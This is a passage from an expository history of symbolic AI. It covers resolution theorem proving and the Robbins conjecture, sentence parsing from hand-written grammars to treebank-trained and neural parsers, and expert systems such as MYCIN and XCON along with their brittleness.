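We can know that a proof exists without knowing how long it will take to find. In the family example, the four clauses form six pairs. Three of the pairs match, two of them in two different ways, so a program that tried every match would produce five new clauses in the first round. Only one of these is in the proof above. Another is that any parent of Ann's is a grandparent of Bob's, which is true but doesn't help with this proof.

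The next round has more pairs to try. Suppose every pair yields exactly one new clause. Four clauses then grow to 10 after one round, 49 after two, 1,180 after three and 695,614 after four. In real problems the number grows less regularly, since many pairs don't match. But clauses also tend to get longer, because a new clause contains everything in the two clauses it came from except the two statements that cancel.

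Some resolution searches never end. From "0 is a number" and "if x is a number, so is its successor", resolution derives that 1 is a number, then 2, then 3, and so on. Robinson gave a rule that detects this case, but no rule can detect every endless search, because Alonzo Church had proved in 1936 that no procedure decides every question in first-order logic.

In the same year as Robinson's paper, *Efficiency and completeness of the set of support strategy in theorem proving* (Wos, Robinson and Carson, 1965) proposed a way to avoid much of the useless work. (This Robinson was George Robinson, a colleague of Lawrence Wos's at Argonne National Laboratory.) The axioms of a mathematical theory are normally consistent, so combining them only with one another can never produce a contradiction. The set-of-support strategy therefore requires at least one of the two clauses in each step to come from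 the denied conclusion or descend from it.

With clause 4 as the set of support, the first round of the family example produces one new clause instead of five. The second produces three: Bob has no children, Ann is not Bob's parent, and Ann is not her own parent. The last doesn't help, but each of the other two contradicts a known fact, so one more step completes the proof. The strategy returns to the Logic Theorist's method of working from the goal, and resolution is still guaranteed to find a proof eventually.

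Another remedy is to delete redundant clauses. If a program already has "Ann has no grandchildren", it can discard "Cy is not Ann's grandchild", which is a special case. This technique, called subsumption, also comes from Robinson's paper, and Wos thought it should have been considered more important than resolution. A program can also choose which clause to use next, for example by preferring short ones but sometimes taking the oldest so that long clauses eventually get used. Argonne's prover Otter worked this way, and Bonacina traces the main loop of today's provers, such as E and Vampire, back to Otter.

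None of this removes the combinatorial explosion. Bonacina says it is still standard practice to prove that a method is complete and then run incomplete versions of it, because they find more proofs in the time available. This is again heuristic search, and people choose many of the heuristics.

### The Robbins conjecture

The best result of this approach before 2000 concerned Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to define it. Writing + for "or" and n for "not", they are:

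x + y = y + x

(x + y) + z = x + (y + z)

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Soon afterwards Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could replace the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Neither could prove it or find a counterexample. Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the century, gave the problem to many students and colleagues, who also failed to solve it.

William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture on 10 October 1996. McCune (1996) reports in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* that the successful search took about eight days on one processor and used about 30 megabytes of memory. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*, which McCune originally wrote, gives a total of fourteen searches of several days each and about five weeks of computing.

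EQP's proof built on years of human work. In 1979 Steve Winker learned of the problem, and Wos suggested looking for extra conditions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. Winker found that a very weak condition is enough, namely that two elements C and D exist for which n(C + D) = n(C). He proved this by hand, with some insight from computer searches. EQP had to show that every Robbins algebra meets this condition. It assumed that no such pair exists and derived a contradiction, just as the family example assumed that Ann had no grandchild.

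EQP itself contained a good deal of human judgement. A sum of five different terms can be written in 1,680 ways by varying the order and the brackets, and EQP treated them all as one expression. This saved many steps, but two expressions could then match in an enormous number of ways. A heuristic kept only the simplest matches, which in some cases cut the inferences from a pair of equations from millions to tens, but the matches it discarded could have included every route to a proof. McCune also varied the limits on the size of equations and the rule for choosing the next one. Mathesis Universalis (1997) quotes his description of the routine, in which the user ran the program, observed the output, adjusted the settings and ran it again.

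The computer did the hard part. Its final search was automatic and found a step that able mathematicians had failed to find for sixty years. Computers also proved Winker's result automatically in 1996, and in later searches EQP derived Huntington's equation directly. To check EQP's proof, McCune used it to guide Otter to a more detailed version. A separate program, simple enough for people to inspect, then verified that version. Proof assistants such as Lean now similarly check proofs written by neural networks.

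But mathematicians who studied the proof carefully gained little insight into the problem, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics, and every proof known by 2000 derived from EQP's. EQP's proof came 29 years after the deadline in Simon's forecast about mathematics, and the program supplied only the proof, since the conjecture was Robbins's.

### The mutilated checkerboard

Cutting two diagonally opposite corners off an 8 by 8 checkerboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover them all?

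Thirty-one dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the remaining board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each. The same argument works for any board with an even number of squares on a side.

One way to state the problem for a theorem prover is to use 108 letters, one for each place a domino could lie. Each letter means "there is a domino here", and the prover is also given clauses requiring every square to have exactly one domino on it. A table of all the cases would need 2^108 rows, or about 3 followed by 32 zeros, whereas the Logic Theorist's theorems needed at most eight. A sensible search skips nearly all of these cases, but it can still spend a very long time trying different arrangements of dominoes, and a proof for one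 board would not prove the result for the next size up.

John McCarthy, the inventor of LISP, set this problem as a challenge in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures* (1964). He pointed out that the puzzle is easy to state in first-order logic but that the usual argument, which depends on counting colours, does not readily translate. He conjectured that it would be very difficult for theorem-proving programs. It is difficult for resolution because the clauses here contain no variables and, as Robinson noted, resolving such clauses produces only new clauses made of statements that were already present. None of the 108 letters represents a colour, so resolution cannot introduce colour into the proof.

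A person can add it. According to *Mutilated chessboard problem*, short proofs are possible using resolution with additional variables, which are new letters that stand for combinations of the old ones. Symbols can therefore express a short argument, but someone has to think of the right new symbols, and these programs had no good way of doing so.

In *Notes on Lee Blaine's thesis Programs for Structured Proofs* (1980), McCarthy complained that none of the examples required a concept missing from the theorem's statement, such as the colours of the squares in the mutilated checkerboard problem. His *The Mutilated Checkerboard in Set Theory* (2001) stated both the problem and the colouring argument in the language of set theory, and he knew of no system that would accept either one. By then he was asking only for a program that could *check* an argument that a person had supplied.

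### Does this show that symbols are sufficient?

The theorem provers are strong evidence for part of the sufficiency claim. Before 1956 it was reasonable to suspect that finding a proof required more than rearranging marks by rules. The Logic Theorist made that doubtful for easy theorems, and EQP ruled it out for at least one hard one. The mutilated checkerboard shows that people had not yet written a program that was good at creating new symbols. It doesn't refute the sufficiency claim, because Newell and Simon's definition allows a system to create them.

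However, Newell and Simon claimed that symbol systems were sufficient for intelligent action in any real situation, and real situations don't come written as clauses. In the family example, somebody had already decided that parenthood was the relation that mattered and that Bob was the same person in clauses 2 and 3. They had also decided whether a stepfather counts as a parent. If any of these decisions had been wrong, the program would still have reached its conclusion, with no sign of the error.

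Mathematicians, like theorem provers, work on problems that other people have formulated. Tarski's students received the Robbins problem as three equations, just as EQP did, so in that respect the comparison was fair. But the students could also find the seminar room, follow what Tarski said and decide whether a problem was worth their time. The theorem provers offer no evidence that symbol manipulation can do these things, because nobody had first expressed those tasks as formulas.

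## Parsing sentences, from hand-written grammars to learned parsers

A program that turned ordinary English into symbol structures could spare people much of the work of writing problems as formulas for a theorem prover. English looks well suited to this because it already comes as separate words in a definite order. Magerman (1994), in *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition*, recalls that early AI researchers expected to solve the problem quickly, but they still had not solved it thirty years later.

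### A grammar and a chart

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky described phrase-structure grammars, which are lists of rules for dividing a phrase into smaller phrases and finally into words. (Chomsky thought English also needed rules that rearrange whole trees.) A few rules are enough for a few sentences:

- S → NP VP (a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase)
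- VP → V NP (a verb phrase is a verb followed by a noun phrase)
- NP → Det N (a noun phrase is a determiner, such as "the", followed by a noun)
- NP → Ann
- Det → the
- V → saw
- N → man
- N → saw

Parsing a sentence means working out how the grammar's rules could have produced it. The result is a parse tree, a symbol structure that can be written with brackets, as in [Ann [saw [the man]]] for "Ann saw the man". "Saw" is a verb here, but it can also be a noun, meaning the tool. Anything labelled NP (noun phrase) can go wherever a rule calls for an NP.

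The CKY method, named after John Cocke, Tadao Kasami and Daniel Younger, finds every parse tree by filling in a table, or chart. It begins with single words and moves on to longer stretches of words. It tries every way of splitting each stretch in two and checks whether a rule joins the labels of the two parts.

| Length of stretch | Starting at "Ann" | Starting at "saw" | Starting at "the" | Starting at "man" |
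|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | NP | V, N | Det | N |
| 2 words | none | none | NP | |
| 3 words | none | VP | | |
| 4 words | S | | | |

"The man" is a Det followed by an N, so it gets the label NP. "Ann saw" gets no label, because no rule joins an NP to a V or an N. "Saw the man" is a VP, because cutting it after "saw" gives a V and an NP. The other cut, after "the", fails because "saw the" has no label. Cutting the full four words after "Ann" gives an NP and a VP, which make a sentence. No rule can use "saw" as a noun here, so only the verb reading remains.

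A sentence of n words requires (n³ − n)/6 cuts, which is 10 for the four-word example and 1,330 for a sentence of twenty words. This number grows much more slowly than the number of clauses in resolution. The chart records each phrase only once, however many trees contain it.

Phrase-structure grammars succeeded completely on programming languages, because people design those languages to suit the parser. A careless grammar would allow two trees for 2 + 3 × 4, one giving 20 and the other 14, so language designers write the rules to allow only the second. A compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, can then find the single tree of any correct program, and it rejects everything else with an error message. The programmer has to change the text to fit the grammar, but nobody can make people writing English do the same.

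### Toy blocks and moon rocks

One way around the difficulty was to choose a small subject. In about 1970 Terry Winograd of MIT wrote SHRDLU, a program that conversed in typed English about a robot arm and a table of coloured toy blocks. The computer simulated both the arm and the table, according to the web page *SHRDLU the Robot*. SHRDLU obeyed commands, answered questions, accepted new information and could give reasons for what it had done. The summary *Winograd's SHRDLU* reports that Winograd thought the best way to test a complex model of language was to write a program that understood language within some domain.

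Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* describes how SHRDLU combined a full syntactic analysis with a "heuristic understander", which used the rest of the conversation and general facts about the world to decide what a sentence meant. The command "Put the block in the box on the table" can mean that a block already in the box should go on the table, or that the block should go into a box that stands on the table. If the box is empty, only the second reading makes sense, and a program with a complete list of where everything is can easily check this.

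Magerman attributed SHRDLU's success to its world of blocks, where a small number of predicates (symbols for properties and relations) described everything that could be true or happen on the table. He thought that describing even a small part of the real world this way would be daunting, and perhaps impossible.

LUNAR had a more practical purpose. NASA wanted geologists to be able to consult its chemical analyses of the Apollo rocks without learning a programming language or knowing that the database listed high-alkali rocks as TYPEAS. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) describes the system, which had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of 13,000 chemical entries. It could answer questions such as "In which breccias is the average concentration of titanium greater than 6 percent?" (Breccias are rocks made of cemented fragments.)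 LUNAR parsed the question into a tree, then used hand-written rules to match patterns in the tree and assemble a short program. The program went through the breccias one at a time, averaged the titanium measurements for each, and listed those whose average was above 6%.

Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI* says that geologists typed 111 questions into LUNAR at a lunar science conference in 1971. Woods reports that LUNAR answered 78% correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical slips, such as dictionary mistakes, and only 10% because of serious parsing or interpretation problems. This was impressive because the geologists had no instructions about how to phrase their questions. However, the test left out comparisons, which LUNAR could not yet handle, and questions about anything not in the database. LUNAR never went into regular use.

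Woods had tried to develop a method that would work for more than one subject. Before LUNAR, he had used the same approach to interpret questions about airline timetables, and then questions about the parser's own grammar, which he chose because nobody had designed that grammar to serve as a database. The method worked on new subjects, but for each one someone had to supply the vocabulary and the rules that connected that vocabulary to the data. Magerman saw the same weakness in early parsers generally and called it the "Toy Problem Syndrome", in which a researcher solves one simple example of a general problem but the solution doesn't extend to the rest.

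### The man with the telescope

Ordinary sentences are longer than "Ann saw the man", and many contain prepositional phrases, such as "with the telescope". Covering them takes three more rules, along with the new words:

- PP → P NP (a prepositional phrase is a preposition followed by a noun phrase)
- NP → NP PP (a prepositional phrase can belong to a noun)
- VP → VP PP (a prepositional phrase can belong to a verb)

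"Ann saw the man with the telescope" now has two trees. In one Ann looks through the telescope, and in the other the man has it. Adding "in the park" gives five:

- Ann used the telescope, and saw the man while in the park.
- Ann used the telescope that is in the park.
- The man had the telescope, and Ann saw him while in the park.
- The man who had the telescope is the man in the park.
- The man had the telescope that is in the park.

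Two choices for the telescope and three for the park would make six combinations, but the grammar excludes the one in which Ann uses the telescope and the man is in the park. This is because "the man" and "in the park" are no longer next to each other once "with the telescope" belongs to the verb.

| Prepositional phrases after "saw the man" | Parse trees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
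| 4 | 42 |
| 5 | 132 |

These are the Catalan numbers, which Church and Patil discuss in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* (1982). They count the ways of bracketing an expression. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, the formula is:

Cat(n) = C(2n, n) − C(2n, n − 1)

The first term counts all sequences of n opening and n closing brackets, and the second removes those in which a bracket closes before it opens. With k prepositional phrases after "saw the man", n is k + 1, so five phrases give 924 − 792 = 132 trees.

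Church and Patil checked the formula against a working parser, using sentences such as "It was the number of products of products", where the phrases can attach only to nouns and so have one fewer place to go. With nine phrases, the parser still found 4,862 trees. "Ann saw the man" with nine three-word phrases would have 16,796 trees, although the sentence is only 31 words long and CKY fills in its chart with just 4,960 cuts. Deciding which tree the speaker meant is therefore harder than finding the trees.

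Grammar doesn't help with that decision. Magerman compares "Print the file in the buffer" with "Print the file on the printer". Both have the same kinds of words in the same order, so a grammar that deals only in nouns, verbs and prepositions gives both the same two trees. People know that buffers can contain files and that one prints on a printer, just as they know that one can see with a telescope but not with a beard. But this knowledge doesn't always settle the meaning. If two men are in view and one is carrying a telescope, "the man with the telescope" probably means him.

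### How far hand-written grammars got

Developers tried to write this knowledge down. Some added restrictions on which words could go together, and others scored each construction by hand. According to Magerman, they typically worked through sentences one at a time, changing the rules to correct each mistake. The process could take years, and a change made for a new sentence might undo an earlier correction.

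Other sentences had the opposite problem and got no tree at all. Osborne (1994), in *Learning Unification-Based Natural Language Grammars*, notes that on unrestricted text even grammars meant for wide coverage often failed to generate sentences that people judge grammatical. Adding rules helps, but every new rule also creates new trees for sentences the grammar already covered.

Magerman's thesis describes some of the ways developers coped. TACITUS, a system built at the research institute SRI to extract information from documents, broke sentences of more than 60 words into pieces and could skip sentences that a statistical filter marked as irrelevant. Its successor, FASTUS, looked for fixed patterns instead of fully parsing sentences. This was sensible for finding a few facts in a report, but it did not solve the parsing problem.

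IBM made one of the most sustained attempts to parse sentences with a hand-written grammar, using text from computer manuals, which is easier to parse than unrestricted text. Black, Lafferty and Roukos combined rules written by linguists with a statistical model. The rules were meant to be broad enough to include the correct tree among the candidates, and the model chose one. After about ten years of development, the parser's output passed the test for 69% of 1,473 new sentences averaging 13.7 words. A parse passed if none of its phrases partly overlapped a phrase in the correct tree, so it could pass with wrong labels or missing phrases.

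### Learning from a treebank

A treebank is a collection of sentences for which people have drawn parse trees. The best known is the Penn Treebank. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993), in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, report that in its first three years the project labelled more than 4.5 million words with their parts of speech and marked the phrases in over half of the text. They estimate an error rate of 3% for the part-of-speech labels.

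A program can calculate a grammar's weights by counting how often each rule occurs in a treebank. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 noun phrases in the treebank consist of a smaller noun phrase and a prepositional phrase. The rule NP → NP PP gets a probability of 0.3. If 200 of every 1,000 verb phrases consist of a smaller verb phrase and a prepositional phrase, VP → VP PP gets 0.2. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules, and the parser picks the most probable tree.

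This isn't enough to resolve the telescope ambiguity. The two trees for "saw the man with the telescope" use the same rules, except that one has NP → NP PP where the other has VP → VP PP. With these numbers, the parser would always attach "with the telescope" to "the man", and it would make the same choice in every other sentence of this form, whatever the words were.

The parsers of the 1990s therefore made the probabilities depend on words. Magerman's *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing* (1995) describes SPATTER, which builds a tree through a series of small decisions, such as what part of speech a word has or whether a phrase ends there. Each decision has a probability that can depend on the sentence S and on all the earlier decisions, and the probability of the tree T is their product:

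P(T | S) = P(d₁ | S) × P(d₂ | d₁, S) × P(d₃ | d₁, d₂, S) × …

A treebank has far too few sentences to estimate a separate number for every possible history, so SPATTER learned which questions about the history were useful. For the word "bear", a useful question might be which word comes before it, since "bear" is almost certainly a noun after "the". Other questions could be about the main word of a neighbouring phrase. SPATTER identified each word by the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions derived from an automatic grouping of the vocabulary, so it could treat similar words alike without a hand-written list.

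Magerman trained SPATTER on 30,800 sentences from computer manuals and tested it on the same 1,473 sentences as IBM's grammar. It passed on 76% (78% in his thesis a year earlier), against IBM's 69%. IBM's parser already used statistics to choose among trees, so the comparison mainly shows that a parser could also do without a hand-written grammar. People had still drawn the trees for the 30,800 training sentences, however, and in the thesis only about 35% of SPATTER's own trees exactly matched the human ones. Magerman had hoped to show that linguists were unnecessary. He concluded instead that they were needed to identify what information a parser should consider, but were much worse at working out how to weigh it.

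The Penn Treebank also gave researchers a common test, in which they train a parser on sections 2 to 21 of its Wall Street Journal text and test it on section 23. Precision (P) is the share of the parser's phrases that also appear in the human tree, with the same words and the same label. Recall (R) is the share of the human phrases that the parser finds. F1 combines them into a single score, 2PR/(P + R). SPATTER reached 86% on both measures for sentences of up to 40 words. Ratnaparkhi's *A Linear Observed Time Statistical Parser Based on Maximum Entropy Models* (1997) reported about 87% precision and 86% recall. Charniak's *A Maximum-Entropy-Inspired Parser* (2000) raised the average of the two to 90.1% for sentences of up to 40 words.

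### Neural networks choose the tree

Kitaev and Klein (2018), in *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder*, replaced the counted probabilities with a neural network. Their parser gives a score to every stretch of words under every possible label, and the score of a tree T is the sum of the scores of its phrases:

s(T) = Σ s(i, j, l)

Here i and j are the positions where a phrase begins and ends, and l is its label. With the labels used above, the trees for "saw the man with the telescope" differ in just one phrase. One contains the verb phrase "saw the man", and the other contains the noun phrase "the man with the telescope". The parser chooses between the trees by comparing the scores of those two phrases.

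These scores can depend on every word in the sentence, unlike the probability of a rule. The network represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list with a weighted average of information from the other words, a process called attention. It learns how to compute the weights. When Kitaev and Klein prevented a trained network from attending to words more than ten places away, its F1 score on development data fell from 93.15 to 89.83. Training adjusts the network until the human tree scores higher than every other tree, by a margin that grows with the number of mistakes in the other tree.

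The parser has no rule such as VP → V NP, but it still uses a chart and finds the best tree with a version of CKY. Its output is the same kind of symbol structure as before, with labels that linguists chose. The network learned how to choose among the trees, which the hand-written systems had failed to do well.

The parser scored 93.55 when it learned only from the treebank, and 95.13 when it used word representations from a second network trained on a large amount of ordinary text. Magerman had suspected in 1994 that very simple representations might work with 10,000 times more data, but he pointed out that anyone who could annotate half a billion sentences by hand would hardly need a parser. Training on ordinary text supplied much of that extra data without hand annotation.

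In 2015 Oriol Vinyals and colleagues did without the chart by treating parsing as translation, with the sentence as input and a bracketed tree as output. In *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing* (2026), Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid did the same with networks already trained on large amounts of text. Their network copies out the sentence and inserts markers where phrases begin and end, but nothing built into it forces the markers to match. Its score is very close to the best they list, which Yuanhe Tian and colleagues achieved in 2020 with a specialised parser.

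| Year | Parser | Score on the Wall Street Journal test |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Magerman's SPATTER | 86 (up to 40 words) |
| 1997 | Ratnaparkhi | 87 precision, 86 recall |
| 2000 | Charniak | 90.1 (up to 40 words) |
| 2015 | Vinyals and colleagues, single network | 88.3 |
| 2018 | Kitaev and Klein, treebank only | 93.55 |
| 2018 | Kitaev and Klein, with pre-trained word representations | 95.13 |
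| 2020 | Tian and colleagues | 96.40 |
| 2026 | Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid | 96.24 |

These scores are for newspaper text, and parsers score lower on other kinds. In *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained Kitaev and Klein's parser on the Wall Street Journal and measured 95.8 on the standard test, but 87.4 on a mixture of dialogue, forum posts, law, literature and reviews. The drop is substantial, but the parser still finds most of the phrases in kinds of text it wasn't trained on.

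### Parsing after language models

LUNAR had to build a tree before it could answer a question. A language model, which is a network trained to predict the next piece of text, answers questions and writes grammatical sentences without anyone supplying a tree, and some of those sentences have structures absent from its training text. A system can therefore use language well without people designing its grammar. Such a network may still have something like a tree inside it. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews a large body of research on what these networks learn about syntax.

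Language models have been poor at writing out parse trees on request. Given five examples, GPT-4 scored 73.4 in Zhang and colleagues' Wall Street Journal test, and the open model Llama-3-70B scored 47.9. Their trees tended to be too flat, with too many parts joined at one level, and sometimes contained words that were not in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 relevant rules retrieved from the treebank, its score rose to 83.5.

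Models newer than GPT-4 have had trouble too. *AfriSUD* (2026) tests models on African languages using dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on and label the link. Given five examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro attached 73.0% of words correctly and got both the link and the label right for 59.2%. The gap was smaller in *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026). Gemini 3 with well-chosen examples did better than one specialised parser but worse than that parser's newer version.

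These scores are weak evidence about how well the models understand grammar. A treebank follows detailed conventions about where phrases end and what to call them, which most fluent English speakers could not reproduce either. Models score much higher when given examples of the conventions. In the African tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 16.5% of links correctly without examples and 52.5% with them.

Parsers have become more of a specialist tool. Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid list machine translation and information extraction among the uses of parse trees, but only one of the works they cite for such uses was published after 2022. Linguists still use trees directly. *A Scalable Pipeline for Estimating Verb Frame Frequencies Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares a language model with two conventional parsers at counting how often each verb appears in different constructions. Language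 models can also help train parsers. *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* (2025) used one to produce artificial training trees, which raised a parser's average score on unfamiliar kinds of text from 87.79 to 88.52.

Psychologists use parsers to study reading. A sentence can lead readers towards one parse tree and then turn out to have another. People slow down at that point more than language models predict, possibly because the models keep track of more possible trees at once than people do. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tested this with 20 networks that build explicit trees as they read, trained on sentences that Kitaev and Klein's parser had annotated.

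## Expert systems, Cyc and the discovery of brittleness, 1965 to the 2020s

Like LUNAR, an expert system covers a single narrow subject. It stores a specialist's knowledge explicitly, usually as if-then rules, and applies it to new cases.

Stanford researchers began DENDRAL, the first expert system, in 1965. It generated possible structures for a molecule and tested them against data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces. At first the chemistry was part of the program code. A function called WEIGHT returned 12 for carbon, and programmers had to change it for each new element or isotope. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on the Stanford work, they soon moved such facts into tables, which were much easier to extend. Keeping knowledge separate from the program that uses it became the defining feature of expert systems.

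### Rules with numbers

The best-known expert system was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating blood infections and, later, meningitis. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a version with 200 rules, and by 1978 MYCIN had almost 500. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true) that expressed how strongly the rule's conditions supported its conclusion.

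The program that decides which rules to apply is called the inference engine. MYCIN's engine works backwards from a goal, as the Logic Theorist did. To identify an organism, it finds the rules that draw conclusions about identity and tries to establish their conditions, either by asking the doctor or by finding further rules. Here is a chain of three rules, of which the first is invented and the others are MYCIN's own, slightly reworded:

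1. If the patient has recently had bowel surgery, the organism entered through the gut (0.6).
2. If the culture came from the blood, and the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), and it entered through the gut, then it is bacteroides (0.9).
3. If the organism is bacteroides, choose from clindamycin, chloramphenicol, erythromycin, tetracycline and carbenicillin.

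If the doctor is certain about the surgery and the laboratory results, rule 1 gives 0.6 for entry through the gut. Conditions joined by "and" are only as certain as the weakest of them, so the conditions of rule 2 together also get 0.6. Multiplying by the rule's own factor of 0.9 gives 0.54 for bacteroides. MYCIN ignores conditions at or below 0.2, so 0.54 is enough for rule 3 to apply. The drugs in rule 3 also have scores, from 0.99 for the first two down to 0.27 for carbenicillin, and MYCIN checks for problems such as allergies before it recommends one.

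When two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, the combined factor is:

x + y(1 − x)

If another rule supported bacteroides with 0.4, the total would rise to 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.46, or about 0.72.

These numbers look like probabilities but are not. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective by MYCIN's developers, relates the factor for favourable evidence roughly to the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, P(h), and after it, P(h | e):

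CF ≈ (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

Under MYCIN's original definition, evidence that raises the probability of a diagnosis from 20% to 60% has a certainty factor of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, because it closes half the gap to certainty. However, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that this definition is inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined the factors. MYCIN's method also let weak evidence add up too easily. Twenty rules with a factor of 0.2 each would bring a diagnosis to almost 0.99, even if they all relied on much the same symptoms.

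The developers knew about these problems. A proper probability calculation would have needed more numbers than their specialists could supply. Small errors also turned out to matter little, since four or five degrees of certainty were enough for MYCIN's subject. According to *The Certainty Factor Model*, the method became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

### Ten patients with meningitis

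*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten varied and difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

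Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
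|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best Stanford specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to show which was better. It seems to have prescribed about as well as the specialists. Nobody scored very high, because the judges disagreed with one another. In one case most of them approved of MYCIN's drugs for tuberculosis, but two found them unacceptable. The hospital's own doctors also never missed a treatable cause, but they often gave more drugs than necessary. In eight cases they prescribed two or three drugs, but in six of them one or none would have been enough.

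Using the same summaries for everyone made the comparison fair, but people had already done part of the work by suspecting meningitis, ordering the tests and deciding which findings to include. MYCIN's developers had intended to test it on hospital wards, where those steps would have mattered more, but they never did, and they stopped work on its medical rules in 1978.

### XCON at Digital

R1, the most successful commercial system, had an easier subject. Digital Equipment Corporation sold VAX computers as collections of parts, and a customer's order might lack a cable or include parts that did not fit together. In 1978 John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon began working with Digital on R1, a program to complete and correct these orders. Three earlier attempts to automate the job had failed. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that Digital, which called the program XCON, used it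 regularly from January 1980.

XCON works forwards from the order, using rules that select each step based on the current state of the configuration, such as which module comes next and whether there is room for it. It produces a corrected order with diagrams of how the 90 or so components fit together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that it handled over 97% of orders for the VAX-11. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy, and one estimate put the savings at $25 million a year.

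The 1980 prototype had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts. After more than 50 person-years of work, the system had about 3,500 rules. That is roughly one new rule per person-week, though the work also included other improvements, such as making the system faster. About 35% of the new rules covered new types of computer, and another 15% covered new jobs, such as planning where the cabinets would stand. Somewhat under 40% were major refinements of what the program already did. Digital almost cancelled the project three times, because people there expected an expert and the prototype kept making mistakes. Bobrow and colleagues describe the cost of maintenance in 1986 as "still high", but well worth paying.

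Digital could keep XCON up to date because the system dealt only with the company's own products. Its engineers had designed every part, and when the company introduced a new one, somebody there already knew what it connected to. Doctors have no such advance knowledge of new diseases. They came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and MYCIN returned "unrecognized response" when a user entered the name of any bacterium not in its knowledge base.

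### Answers outside the subject

That reply was unhelpful but safe. Expert systems were more dangerous when they recognised every term in the input and still gave bad advice. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) gives the example of someone telling MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were up. MYCIN had symbols for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none for death, so no rule could take account of the danger. McCarthy expected that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea anyway. He thought MYCIN worked reasonably well as long as its user had common sense.

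McCarthy called such programs brittle, meaning that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quote this definition in *CYC* and describe brittleness more generally as software failing on problems its builders did not foresee.

Douglas Lenat liked to tell of a program for diagnosing skin diseases. He answered its questions about spots and colour by describing his rusty car, and the program diagnosed measles. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on Lenat's work, attributes such failures to missing general knowledge, such as the fact that inanimate objects don't get diseases. MYCIN's developers had to supply some of this knowledge themselves, including a rule that male patients are not pregnant, which they added partly to keep the program from looking stupid.

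Such gaps are hard to notice because people fill them in as they read. Lenat and colleagues give the example of a rule that if a doctor asks whether a patient has some condition and the answer is yes, the patient has it. The rule fails if someone lies about drug use or misunderstands the question, though it seems sensible. The program cannot allow for either case because its only link to the idea of an interview is the name of a function that returns "yes", "no" or "unknown". If codes replaced the names, the rule would become "if F083(A, B, C) is D, conclude F002(B, C)", and the program would run exactly as before, like Chalmers's circus program with APPLE in place of ELEPHANT.

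### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Any single mistake was easy to correct with another rule, but there were so many mistakes, and each rule had to come from an expert. At Stanford a programmer called a knowledge engineer interviewed the expert, wrote or changed some rules, ran old cases to see whether anything had broken, discussed the problems with the expert and started again. Researchers called the slowness of this process the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

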